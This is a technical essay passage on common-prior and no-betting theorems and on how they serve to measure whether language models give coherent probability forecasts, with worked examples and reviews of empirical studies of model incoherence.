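Yossi Feinberg, a student of Aumann's, proved it independently in his 1996 thesis, using the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, and published it in 2000. Samet wrote his three-page geometric proof, published in 1998, in response to both theses. Morris recalls that Samet found the earlier proofs mysterious and wanted to understand them better.

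Morris took the theorem to show that people with different priors don't always have a reason to trade, while Feinberg wanted to define a common prior purely in terms of people's present beliefs. Economists in the 1990s were arguing about whether a prior means anything if there was never a time before people received their information. The theorem avoids this problem because its betting condition involves only the beliefs people have now and those they would have had in other states, so it doesn't matter whether anyone ever held the prior.

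### A prior that ignores the disagreement

The theorem requires only that some prior fits everyone, and a prior can fit by giving zero probability to the states where people disagree. Conditioning on an event with probability zero is undefined, so any beliefs people hold in those states are compatible with the prior.

Hellman and Pintér give a simple case. Two people both learn whether the state is in {1,2} or in {3,4}. After {1,2}, both think the two states equally likely. After {3,4}, the first person still does, but the second is certain of state 3. They openly disagree on the same evidence, yet they have a common prior, (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). No agreeable bet exists, because after {1,2} they agree about the value of every payoff and so can't both expect to win. They can both expect to win only after {3,4}. For example, if the first person loses 1 to the second in state 3 and wins 2 in state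 4, the first expects to gain 1/2 and the second expects to gain 1.

The set {3,4} is a *closed group*, meaning that in each of its states, everyone is certain that the true state belongs to it. To exclude the bet above, we can require the prior to give positive probability to every closed group. Some bets are still possible under this requirement. Suppose Ben is certain, without looking, that a coin landed heads, while Ann looks at it. A prior that gives heads probability 1 fits both of them. It also gives positive probability to every closed group, because Ben's certainty means that every such group includes heads. But if the coin landed tails, Ann knows that Ben is wrong, and he would see no harm in promising to pay her 1 for tails.

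Morris's version of the theorem closes this gap by requiring the prior to give positive probability to every cell of every person. The corresponding bet is one in which nobody ever expects to lose and at least one person expects to gain in at least one state. The three versions compare as follows:

| A common prior with positive probability for | exists unless there is a bet in which |
|---|---|
| at least one closed group | everyone expects to gain in every state |
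| every closed group | everyone expects to gain throughout some closed group |
| every cell of every person | nobody ever expects to lose, and someone somewhere expects to gain |

In Samet's picture, the basic theorem's condition holds if the sets of priors share any point, even one on their edges. Morris's version requires them to share a point in the interior of each set. Two segments, for example, must meet at a point that is not an endpoint of either.

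Hellman and Pintér leave the choice between the versions to the modeller. But if the question is whether every stated probability follows from one prior by conditioning, the basic version is too lenient. Ninety-nine out of a hundred closed groups could be contradictory and the whole set would still pass, as long as the remaining group was consistent. Morris's version fits the question better, because a probability can't follow by conditioning on something to which the prior gives probability zero.

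The weaker kind of bet is also easier to find. In the box example, Ann could bet Ben 1 at even money that the state is AX or BY. Ben always expects to break even. Ann expects to break even after B and to gain 1/3 after A. Nobody expects to lose, so this single bet on one event is enough to rule out a common prior in Morris's sense. The uneven payments in the agreeable bet only spread Ann's gain across all four cells.

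For the box, all three versions give the same result. Ann and Ben never give probability zero to a state that their evidence allows, so a common prior that gave one state positive probability would have to do the same for every state in its cell, then for every state in the overlapping cells, and so on. Since the cells connect all four states, all four would have positive probability. The versions differ only if there are several closed groups or someone is certain of something their evidence doesn't establish.

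### How far from a common prior?

Exact consistency is fragile because the four cells form a loop. If Ann's answer after A were 0.501 and the other three were 1/2, there would again be no common prior. Suppose Ben could also read the label whenever he saw X. His cell for X would split in two, which would remove his answer of 1/2 after X and turn the loop into a chain. The prior (2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5) would then fit the three remaining answers. In fact, some prior would fit whatever three answers they gave, because one can follow the chain from state to state and set each probability from the one before.

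Hellman and Samet prove a general result of this kind in *How Common Are Common Priors?*, for information that links all the states into one commonly known set. If every finer division of the cells would break up that set, then every possible collection of beliefs has a common prior. Otherwise, the collections that have one are *nowhere dense*, which implies that even the slightest change in beliefs can leave them without a common prior. So where the cells form loops, a yes-or-no test will almost always find a fault, and the size of the fault is more useful to know.

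Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, measures it by the *prior distance*. For two people, this means choosing one possible prior for each, as close together as possible, adding up the absolute differences between them over all the states, and dividing by two. For the box, the closest pair is:

| | AX | AY | BY | BX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's closest prior | 4/14 | 2/14 | 4/14 | 4/14 |
| Ben's closest prior | 4/14 | 3/14 | 3/14 | 4/14 |

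The two priors differ by 1/14 in each of two states, so the prior distance is 1/14. With more people, we find the single distribution that is as close as possible to everyone's priors and take the average distance from it.

Hellman proves that this distance also measures the best available bet. Doubling the stakes doubles everyone's expected gain, so Hellman limits the stakes by allowing each person's best and worst payments to differ by at most 2. The prior distance is then greater than a number δ if and only if some bet within that limit gives everyone an expected gain above δ in every state.

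In the example, a bet that pays Ann 9 in AX, −15 in AY, 13 in BY and −11 in BX gives both people an expected gain of exactly 1 whatever they learn. The best and worst payments are 28 apart, so scaling the bet down to the limit of 2 leaves each person an expected gain of 1/14. No bet within that limit can guarantee both people more. Under the two priors in the table, Ann's and Ben's expected gains add up to 1/14 of the difference between the payments in BY and AY. That difference can't exceed 2, so the gains add up to at most 1/7. The earlier bet, with payments such as −1.75 and 1.5, guarantees only about 0.051 at the same scale.

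The prior distance also limits how much two people's probabilities for an event can differ when those probabilities are common knowledge: the difference is at most the prior distance. If that distance is zero, the probabilities must be equal, which is Aumann's theorem.

When the prior distance is small, agreeable bets are unattractive. If the distance is one in a billion, a bet that gives each of two people an expected gain of one dollar must have outcomes two billion dollars apart. Hellman uses a similar calculation to show that people with limited budgets or some dislike of risk might never bet, even though an agreeable bet exists. The absence of betting in practice is therefore much weaker evidence of a common prior than a proof that no agreeable bet exists.

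### Which beliefs and which bets the theorem needs

Applying the theorem requires knowing what each person would believe in every state, including those that didn't occur. In *Monologues, Dialogues, and Common Priors*, Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2021) ask what can be learned from just a record of two people who repeatedly announce their probabilities for an event and take account of each other's announcements.

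If Ann and Ben have a common prior, they are in a sense one person with two sets of information, so someone who listened to them alternately should hear a sequence that one person could produce while learning. Suppose Ann repeats 2/3 forever and Ben repeats 1/3 forever. The listener hears 2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 and so on, which never converges. A single learner's probabilities do converge, except in cases that have probability zero, so Ann and Ben can't have a common prior. But Di Tillio and colleagues also show that every finite part of such a record is compatible with a common prior. However long the two have been repeating themselves, they might still be about to agree. The table of answers about the box settles the question with four numbers, because it includes what Ann would have said after the other label and what Ben would have said after the other product.

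Restricting the bets also weakens the conclusion. Morris considers people who may bet with an uninformed outsider about an outcome, such as tomorrow's weather, but not about what the others have learned. If no such bet is agreeable to everyone, each person's beliefs about the outcome, taken separately, fit the outsider's prior. The people may still disagree about how their pieces of information are related.

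### Infinitely many states

The absence of an agreeable bet is equivalent to a common prior when there are finitely many states, but the equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many. A common prior still rules out agreeable bets if the payments all stay below some fixed limit, but it may not if they grow without limit. *Countable spaces and common priors* (Hellman, 2013) gives an example in which two people share the prior 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, yet both always expect to gain from a bet whose payments more than double from each state to the next.

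The absence of a bounded agreeable bet does not prove a common prior, because Feinberg found beliefs that allow neither. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2025) builds on his example. The states form an endless chain in which each person's cells overlap the other's. Most of their probabilities are 1/2, so most neighbouring states must be equally likely. At certain points, however, one person gives odds of 2 to 1, and a prior would have to halve there. The stretches between these points double in length, so each stretch needs as much total probability as the one before. The sum is then infinite, so no prior exists. A bet would have to follow the chain as the bet on the box followed the loop, and its stakes would at least double at each of these points, eventually exceeding any limit.

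The problem doesn't arise if at least one of the people has only finitely many cells, even if there are infinitely many states. For countable spaces in general, Lehrer and Samet replace the single equivalence with three, each pairing a different degree of consistency with a different restriction on bets. All three reduce to the ordinary theorem when there are finitely many states.

Another solution is to allow more kinds of prior. Hellman and Pintér, in *Charges and Bets*, admit distributions that obey the addition rule for finitely many events but not for infinitely many. One such distribution spreads probability evenly over all whole numbers, so that each number has probability zero although together they have probability 1. With these included, a common prior again exists if and only if there is no agreeable bet. An agreeable bet must now give each person an expected gain that stays above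 some fixed positive amount.

Morris's stricter version cannot be fixed as simply. In *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, Hellman and Pintér construct two cases in which the people have the same single common prior, but a bet of Morris's kind exists in only one of them. A common prior therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and Hellman and Pintér prefer to speak of "consistency of beliefs" instead.

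## How does a theorem about several people become a test of one model?

A tester can only ask finitely many questions in finitely many contexts, so the complications of infinite state spaces don't arise. The finite theorem applies once each of its parts has a counterpart in the test:

| In the theorem | In the test |
|---|---|
| State | One complete outcome on the tester's list |
| Person | Context family |
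| What the person has learned (a cell) | Context |
| The person's beliefs after learning it | The model's stated probabilities in that context |
| Common prior | One prior from which the answers in all contexts follow |

The tester supplies the states, and the model never sees the list. For a stock's next daily return, Andrews and Sarkar used four ranges as the states and asked about all 14 events that can be built from them, excluding the impossible event and the certain one.

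A coherent model can look incoherent if the tester's list of outcomes is incomplete. Suppose the tester forgets that a football match can end in a draw, and the model gives 0.45 to a home win and 0.30 to an away win. A bettor who buys both claims for 0.75 seems certain to collect 1, but would collect nothing after a draw. Andrews and Sarkar had a similar problem with forecasts about a company on a trading day years ahead, because the company might no longer be listed on the stock exchange by then. They told the model to assume that the company would still be listed.

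A model is a better subject than a person in one respect. Nobody can observe what a person would have believed in states that didn't occur, but a tester can give a model a favourable report in one session and an unfavourable report in another, with no memory carried between them. If Diotima were a model, the tester could record her mistake in the cell she never reached.

In the theorem, each person has a probability for every event, but a tester has only the probabilities they asked the model for. More priors therefore fit each context family. Those priors still form a convex set, so Samet's plane still exists whenever no prior fits all the families. The bets can then only be on events the tester asked about.

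Common knowledge is the part of the theorem that has to change most. Two traders each have to consider what the other's acceptance reveals, but a model pricing a claim in a session has no trading partner. The test keeps the idea of a closed group of states. A bet counts against the model if it is acceptable at the model's own probabilities in every context belonging to such a group. In the footrace, the contexts link all five states, so the bet has to be acceptable in all four contexts.

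Two different probabilities from contexts with different evidence therefore don't show, on their own, that a model lacks a single prior. A tester who knew only the probabilities and how often they occurred together could still check whether one prior might have produced them. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, study which joint distributions of probabilities can arise among people who share a prior about a yes-or-no question, and the criterion is again that no trade is possible. But testers who write the contexts themselves already know what evidence each one contains.

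### One body of evidence

The simplest case is a single question asked in two contexts that carry the same evidence. The two "people" then have identical cells, so each cell is a closed group and one pair of numbers is enough for the test. If a model gives a stock a 0.40 probability of falling under one wording and 0.62 under another, a bettor can buy a bet on the fall at 0.40, sell it at 0.62 and keep 0.22 whether or not the stock falls. In this case the theorem reduces to the *law of one price*, which requires an event to have the same probability in all contexts that carry the same information about it.

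Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, applies this law to different question formats, languages and paraphrases, and to irrelevant additions. The law holds only across contexts that the model's deployer has declared equivalent in meaning. That judgement can't be checked mathematically, since two wordings that look equivalent may still carry different evidence.

With several questions and one body of evidence, the theorem becomes de Finetti's. Here the tester can compute the best possible bet. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's probability for event *i*, and let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* occurs in state *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses a stake *b*ᵢ on each event, with a negative stake for a sale, and gains *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) on event *i* in state *j*. Andrews and Sarkar solve this problem:

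maximise *t*, subject to Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ≥ *t* in every state *j*, and Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

The number *t* is the gain in the bettor's worst state, and the second condition limits the stakes. The largest *t* is the *arbitrage profit*, the most the bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake. It can't be negative, because the bettor can choose not to bet. In the example with two wordings, it is 0.11, because the bettor makes 0.22 on a total stake of 2.

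Like every linear program, this one has a *dual*, a second problem with the same optimum. Take any coherent forecast, and define the model's errors as the differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the coherent forecast were right, a bet's average gain would be the sum of each stake times the corresponding error. Since the stakes add up to at most 1, that average is at most the largest error, and the gain in the worst state is no higher than the average. Every coherent forecast therefore gives an upper bound on the arbitrage profit. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem to show that the lowest of these bounds equals the profit. The arbitrage profit is therefore the model's largest error against the nearest coherent forecast, meaning the one that makes this largest error as small as possible.

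Seen from both sides, the three contradictory answers about a stock's return look like this:

| Return | Model's probability | Nearest coherent probability | Bettor's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | 0.4111 | buy 1/3 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | 0.3944 | buy 1/3 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | 0.8056 | sell 1/3 |

The first two answers add up to 0.0334 less than the third. Moving each of the three answers by a third of this gap, about 0.0111, makes them coherent, and the bet earns the same amount. Because the two amounts are equal, no coherent forecast can be closer and no bet can earn more. Adding bets on the other 11 events in the set wouldn't raise the profit.

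By the dual, a profit of 0.011 means that whichever prior we attribute to the model, at least one answer is off by 1.1 percentage points or more. Rounding to four decimal places moves an answer by at most 0.00005, so the dual also implies that a coherent forecaster who rounds can lose at most 0.00005 per unit of stake.

The measure depends only on the worst error. When Andrews and Sarkar combined the questions about one stock with the questions about another, without any question linking the two, the profit from the combined set was the larger of the two separate profits. A model with one contradiction would therefore get the same score as a model with fifty unrelated contradictions of the same size.

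### Different evidence and called-off bets

Contexts with different evidence require bets that apply only if the evidence holds. A *called-off bet* on an event A given a condition H works like a wager on a tennis match that the bookmaker refunds if rain stops play. *Interpreting connexive principles in coherence-based probability logic* (2021) defines it as a bet in which the buyer pays *s* × *x* at probability *x* and receives *s* if A and H both occur, nothing if H occurs without A, and the payment back if H doesn't occur. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2013), in *Probabilistic entailment in the setting of coherence*, write the gain from such a bet on an event E at probability *p* as *s* × H × (E − *p*), where H and E are 1 if they occur and 0 if they don't.

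A probability that the model states after "red" is the price of a bet that is off unless the winner wore red. With this rule, the apparent contradictions in the footrace disappear. The uniform prior gives an odd-numbered winner 2/3 after "red" and 1/2 after "north". A bettor who sells at the first price and buys at the second gains as follows:

| Winner | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
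| Sold at 2/3, off unless red | −1/3 | +2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bought at 1/2, off unless north | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +1/6 | +1/6 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The bettor profits if a northern runner wins but is left with only half of the trade if runner 3 wins. The bettor's average profit over the five runners is zero, as it must be for any bet priced from the uniform prior.

A model cannot fail such a test on a single context family if its answers within each context are coherent. In any state, only one of the family's contexts holds, so only the bets against the model's answers in that context count. To win in every state, the bettor would need a Dutch book against each context's answers separately, which their coherence rules out. Equivalently, by Samet's observation, any weighted average of the model's beliefs across the contexts is a prior that fits them all. For example, a model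 would pass if it gave rain a probability of 0.1 after reading a forecast of rain and 0.9 after reading a forecast of dry weather, because those answers fit a prior on which the weather service is usually wrong.

The test gains force when the tester also asks the question before any report arrives. In the language of the theorem, this adds a person who knows nothing. Suppose a model gives an event 0.60 at the start, 0.50 after a favourable report and 0.40 after an unfavourable one. The bettor sells the model a claim at the first price and buys called-off claims at the other two:

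| | Favourable, event occurs | Favourable, doesn't occur | Unfavourable, event occurs | Unfavourable, doesn't occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold at 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| Bought at 0.50, off unless favourable | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Bought at 0.40, off unless unfavourable | 0 | 0 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

In effect, the bettor sells the claim at 0.60 and buys it back once the report is out. The profit is at least 0.10 on a total stake of 3, or about 0.033 per unit staked. Cutting the last stake to 5/6 raises this to its maximum of about 0.035.

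The model has violated the *martingale property*, which requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after new evidence, because no average of 0.50 and 0.40 is 0.60. Hellman and Pintér prove the general result that a bettor can exploit the difference between one person's initial probabilities and later beliefs if and only if the initial probabilities are not a weighted average of the later beliefs.

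The same weights must average the later probabilities to the initial one for every event. Checking that each initial probability lies between the later ones is therefore enough for a single event but not for several. Hellman and Pintér give an example that can be described as an election with three candidates. The model initially gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. A report then reveals whether candidate 3 has won, and if not, the model gives candidates 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Every event's initial probability lies between its two later ones, but candidate 2's probability rises from 0 to 0.1 if candidate 3 has lost, which is impossible if the probabilities come from one prior.

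To exploit this, a bettor takes nine claims on candidate 2 at a price of zero and sells one claim on candidate 1 for 0.1. If candidate 3 wins, the claims are worthless and the bettor keeps the 0.1. If candidate 3 loses, the bettor sells the nine claims for 0.9 in total, buys back the claim on candidate 1 for 0.9, and again keeps the 0.1.

The test becomes even stricter if the model must also give a probability for the report itself. An initial probability of 0.60 is consistent with later probabilities of 0.70 after a favourable report and 0.50 after an unfavourable one, because the later probabilities average 0.60 if the two reports are equally likely. But if the model also assigns a probability of 0.80 to a favourable report, they average 0.66, and a bettor can make a certain profit. The bettor buys a claim on the event at 0.60 and sells it back after the report, gaining 0.10 if the report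 is favourable and losing 0.10 if it isn't. The bettor also sells the model a fifth of a claim on a favourable report for 0.16, and pays out 0.20 if the report is favourable. The bettor's total gain is 0.06 whichever report arrives.

Either an initial question or a second context family that cuts across the first can make it possible for a model to fail the test. The answers about the warehouse and the product are an example of using a second family.

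### Computing a prior or a bet

For answers in many contexts, a tester can search for the prior directly. The unknowns are non-negative weights on the states that add up to 1. Each time the model gives probability *p* to event E in context C, the weights must satisfy

weight(E and C) = *p* × weight(C).

This is the formula for conditioning, with the denominator multiplied out to make it linear in the weights. The program finds weights that satisfy these equations and make the smallest context weight as large as possible. If that maximum is positive, one prior fits all the contexts, and the solver returns it.

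For the earlier answers 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50, each report must have weight 1/2, so the smallest context weight is 1/2. Within the favourable half, the event has weight 0.35 and its complement 0.15. Within the unfavourable half, each has weight 0.25. The equations have no solution for 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, because the event's weight could be at most 0.50 and the first answer requires 0.60.

The remaining possibility is that solutions exist but the best smallest weight is zero. A context with weight zero satisfies its equations whatever the model answered, because both sides are zero. For example, suppose a model is told that the winner of the footrace wore red, and it gives probability 1/2 to the winner having worn blue. When told instead that the winner came from the southern club, it gives probability 1 to runner 4 having won. A prior with all its weight on runner 4 gives the red context weight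 zero, so it solves both equations even though the answer about the shirt is absurd. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) uses a pair of answers with this structure to show that avoiding a sure loss over the whole set is necessary but not sufficient for conditional probabilities to be coherent.

A bettor can still profit from the absurd answer by selling a claim on "blue" at a price of 1/2, with the bet called off unless the winner wore red. The bettor then gains 1/2 whenever a red runner wins and breaks even otherwise. In general, linear programming duality implies that if no prior gives every context positive weight, some combination of called-off bets never loses the bettor money and makes money throughout at least one context. This is an outsider's version of the bet in Morris's stricter theorem, which Hellman and Pintér call an "acceptable" bet.

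The profit from conditional answers also depends on how likely the contexts are. The minimax argument still works, but it multiplies each error by the weight of its context. An answer that is wrong by 0.5 in a context with weight 0.01 contributes as much as an error of 0.005 in an unconditional answer. The arbitrage profit can therefore be small even when the model makes a large error in a rare context, so it is worth reporting the smallest context weight as well.

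Gilio and Sanfilippo use a more lenient procedure. They solve an equivalent system of equations and find the largest weight each context can have. A second round checks only the contexts whose largest possible weight is zero, and the rounds continue in this way until no contexts are left or a round fails. The absurd answer about the shirt fails in the second round. But a model passes if it gives probability 0 to the stock exchange closing tomorrow and, in a session where the exchange has closed, gives probability 0.3 to it reopening within a week. It passes because the second round considers only the closure, and some distribution gives the reopening 0.3.

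No single prior produces both answers by conditioning, so the stricter criterion matches the question. But it can be harsh if the model rounded a probability of one in a million to 0. A tester can allow for rounding by replacing each equation with a pair of inequalities, which keeps the program linear. An answer of 0 to four decimal places then covers everything up to 0.00005.

Hellman gives another algorithm for finite spaces that constructs either a common prior or an agreeable bet. Anyone can verify the result by checking the prior against the answers or calculating the bet's payments in each state.

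### When there are too many states

Andrews notes that solving these programs takes time polynomial in the number of states and events. But the number of states can grow exponentially as days or questions are added. With four ranges for each day's return, there are 4 states for one day and 256 for four days, which is as far as Andrews and Sarkar went. Ten days would have more than a million. A hundred unrelated yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ combinations of answers.

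Cleverer methods can avoid listing all the states, but probably not in every case. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, explains that deciding whether probabilities for logically compound claims are coherent is NP-complete. If a model gives probability 1 to every claim on a list, such as "A or not B" and "B or C", its answers are coherent exactly when all the claims can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem. A fast general test of coherence would therefore solve satisfiability quickly in every case, which no known method does.

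The problem is no harder than that, because coherent answers always have a short proof. If any prior fits *k* answers, then so does one that gives positive weight to at most *k* + 1 states, however many states there are. Incoherence is harder to certify because, although a Dutch book may be short, someone has to confirm that it wins in every state. According to Finger, conditional answers don't make the problem harder unless a single constraint combines several conditions.

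In practice, solvers use a method called column generation. Finger's version starts with a short list of states, some of them impossible, and weights that reproduce the model's answers. It then searches for possible states that let it reduce the weight on the impossible ones. Finding each new state is a satisfiability problem, for which good software exists. The answers are coherent if and only if the weight on impossible states can be reduced to zero.

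The other option is to limit the bettor. Dragonevskiy considers bettors who may combine at most *k* claims, linked by a rule of inference. With two claims, a bettor can exploit a claim and its negation, or one claim at two prices. With three, the bettor can also exploit a claim, a second claim and their conjunction. Dragonevskiy proves that such a bettor's best profit equals the largest contradiction within any of the permitted small sets, and that for a fixed *k* one can compute it in polynomial time. A hundred claims contain 161,700 sets of three, and each set involves at most eight combinations of true and false. (The tester does need to know which of those combinations are possible.)

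Such a test can miss contradictions that involve more claims. In one of Finger's examples, a doctor believes that everyone with a certain disease carries at least two of three genes, and data show that each gene occurs in 60 percent of patients. If the doctor is right, patients carry at least two of the genes on average, but the data imply an average of 1.8.

Written as probabilities, this makes six answers. Each gene has probability 0.6, and for each pair of genes, "at least one of these two is present" has probability 1. A bettor who buys one claim on each gene and sells one claim on each pair gains at least 0.2 in every state. But any five of the six answers are coherent, so a bettor limited to five claims can't make a sure profit. For example, if the doctor drops the claim about one pair, 40 percent of patients could lack both genes in that pair and another 40 percent could lack the third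 gene. Finding such a fault by brute force among a hundred claims would mean checking about 1.2 billion sets of six.

The complexity result concerns checking whether a given set of answers is coherent, but giving coherent answers can be easy. Dragonevskiy's conclusion that any bounded agent, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level therefore doesn't follow from it. A forecaster could keep a fixed list of a thousand states and answer every question with the share of those states in which the claim is true. Its answers would be coherent for any number of claims, because they all come from one prior, and each would take only a thousand quick checks. Giving coherent answers becomes hard if the forecaster must also be certain of a long list of compound facts, because it must then find states in which all of them hold.

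Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, limits bettors in a different way. It is a theory of how to assign probabilities to logical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Dragonevskiy writes that the traders must run in polynomial time but can combine any number of claims. Andrews summarizes the criterion as requiring that no trader earns unbounded profits. This allows contradictions that a trader can exploit for a while, which the arbitrage profit of a single set of answers would count in full.

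## Do models give coherent probabilities when the information stays the same?

Models usually give incoherent probabilities even when the information stays the same, although the degree of incoherence varies greatly between models. Researchers have measured this incoherence since 2023, at first with a few selected rules of probability and more recently with bets that exploit every logical relation in a set of questions.

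### Checks on selected rules

Researchers can check whether forecasts contradict each other before the outcomes are known. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did this for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 with 380 sets of forecasting questions. Some sets paired a question with its negation or with paraphrases. Others asked for forecasts for a series of years, or for probabilities linked by Bayes' rule. Both models broke even the simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1.

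The errors have a pattern. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two of Meta's LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

A sum's distance from zero depended on how many more terms were added than subtracted, as it does with people's probability judgments. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, but none of the models was coherent.

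A pull towards one half would produce this pattern. Suppose a model's answers are always 0.8 times some coherent probability, plus 0.1. If the coherent probabilities in the sum above are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the model answers 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the sum comes to 0.10 instead of 0. But the same model would pass a check that P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B), because each side has two terms and the pull changes both sides equally. A tester who used only rules with the same number of terms on each side would miss the pull.

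Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the list to ten rules and scored them all by the profit a bettor could guarantee. Their measure differs from the arbitrage profit defined earlier. That profit is 0.05 whether a model gives an event 0.5 and its complement 0.6, or gives them 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues wanted the second pair to count as worse, since an error of 0.1 matters more near certainty.

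Paleka and colleagues therefore let prices move as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of a claim from *p* to *p*′ earns ln(*p*′/*p*) if the claim comes true and ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the bettor does best by moving the prices to 0.449 and 0.551, which earns 0.010 whether or not the claim comes true. If the model gives 0.89 and 0.01, the guaranteed profit is 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure if this profit is at least 0.01, so 0.5 and 0.6 only just fail.

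Their conditional check requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B). Suppose a model gives a bill a 0.5 chance of passing the lower house, a 0.6 chance of passing the upper house if it passes the lower one, and a 0.4 chance of passing both. The first two answers imply 0.3 for both houses. At fixed prices, a bettor can exploit this by making two purchases. The first is a claim on the upper house for 0.60, refunded if the lower house rejects the bill. The second is six-tenths of a claim on the lower house, for 0.30. If the lower house passes the bill, the second purchase pays 0.60, which covers the cost of the first. The bettor has in effect bought a claim on both houses for 0.30 and can sell it to the model for 0.40, a guaranteed profit of 0.10. With moving prices the guaranteed profit is 0.011, again just over the threshold.

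Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, some of them with and without step-by-step reasoning. One of the best reasoning models at the time, OpenAI's o1-mini, failed often:

| Check | Failures, prediction-market questions | Failures, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, then A is no more likely than B | 27% | 18% |
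| "A and B" lies within the limits that A and B set | 24% | 23% |
| Conditional check | 41% | 66% |

Some of these failures may come from flaws in the questions. A language model wrote the combined questions and their detailed rules for what counts as a yes, and another model call screened them. If the "negation" of a question doesn't cover every remaining case, even a coherent forecaster can fail the test.

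It is also hard to tell from the failure rates which checks matter. Across the forecasters, profit on the conditional check correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. One plausible reason is that a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation check but fails the conditional one, since 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. The three checks that such a forecaster fails also have the three highest correlations on the news questions.

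Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to remove contradictions between questions and their negations. This made the answers more consistent on negation, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate as forecasts.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar avoid choosing among rules by using a linear program to find the best bet against all 14 answers about a stock's next daily return, taken together. The four return ranges also fix how the events are related, so a badly worded question can't create a false contradiction.

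The main sample covers 100 combinations of a stock and a trading day from August to December 2025. In each session, the model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and answered one question. There are 365,100 answers in total, most of them from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model released just before the sample period.

GPT-OSS-120B lost an average of 0.0021 per unit of stake. It lost at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six of them. These errors are small, but rounding could explain a loss of only 0.00005.

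It was also the most coherent of the 15 models, which included much newer ones such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The least coherent, Mistral AI's Mistral Small 3.2, lost 0.199, almost a hundred times as much. Whichever prior we attribute to that model, at least one of its 14 answers is typically off by about 20 percentage points.

The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

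This contrast is largely due to the task. Daily returns are so hard to predict that if they followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the exact chance of every event would still score about 0.205. An answer that misses the true chance by 0.2 raises the expected squared error on that question by only 0.04, and the average over 14 questions by 0.003. A contradiction of the same size raises the arbitrage profit by almost the full 0.2. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings.

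Random errors in a model's answers may account for some of its arbitrage profit. The profit can't fall below zero, so these errors add to it instead of canceling out. GPT-OSS-120B usually repeated its answers exactly, and averaging five runs lowered its profit only modestly. The other 14 models answered each question once, so it is unclear how much of their profit would remain after averaging.

### More questions, and questions asked together

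The 14 events all concern one stock on one day. Andrews and Sarkar also showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks and asked about 16 combinations, such as both returns falling in their lowest range on the same day. Adding these combinations raised the average profit by 0.0024, slightly more than the whole profit in the main experiment.

Some increase was expected because adding questions can raise the profit but never lower it, so they also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about one stock and four about combinations. In the "linked" sets, the four combinations covered every way the first stock could land in one particular range, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the "dispersed" sets, each combination belonged to a different range, so no such sum applied. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets. A similar comparison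 across two days gave a difference of 0.0021.

Each session still contained one question, so the model had no information about what else was in the set, and this result doesn't mean that it is worse at linked questions. The linked sets only put its answers under one additional exact constraint. A low profit on a loosely connected set of questions is therefore weak evidence that the answers come from a single prior.

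Asking all 14 questions in one session instead reduced the profit almost to zero, about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its complement also helped, but pairing questions with little logical connection made the answers less coherent. Once a model has assigned probabilities to the four ranges, it can get the other ten answers by addition, and it is much more likely to do this when it is given all the questions together.

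So GPT-OSS-120B can answer these questions coherently when one session contains all of them. But fourteen users who each ask one question won't get coherent answers, and Andrews and Sarkar chose separate sessions because real users ask that way. The combined session's answers may also differ from those in the separate sessions, even though they are coherent with each other.

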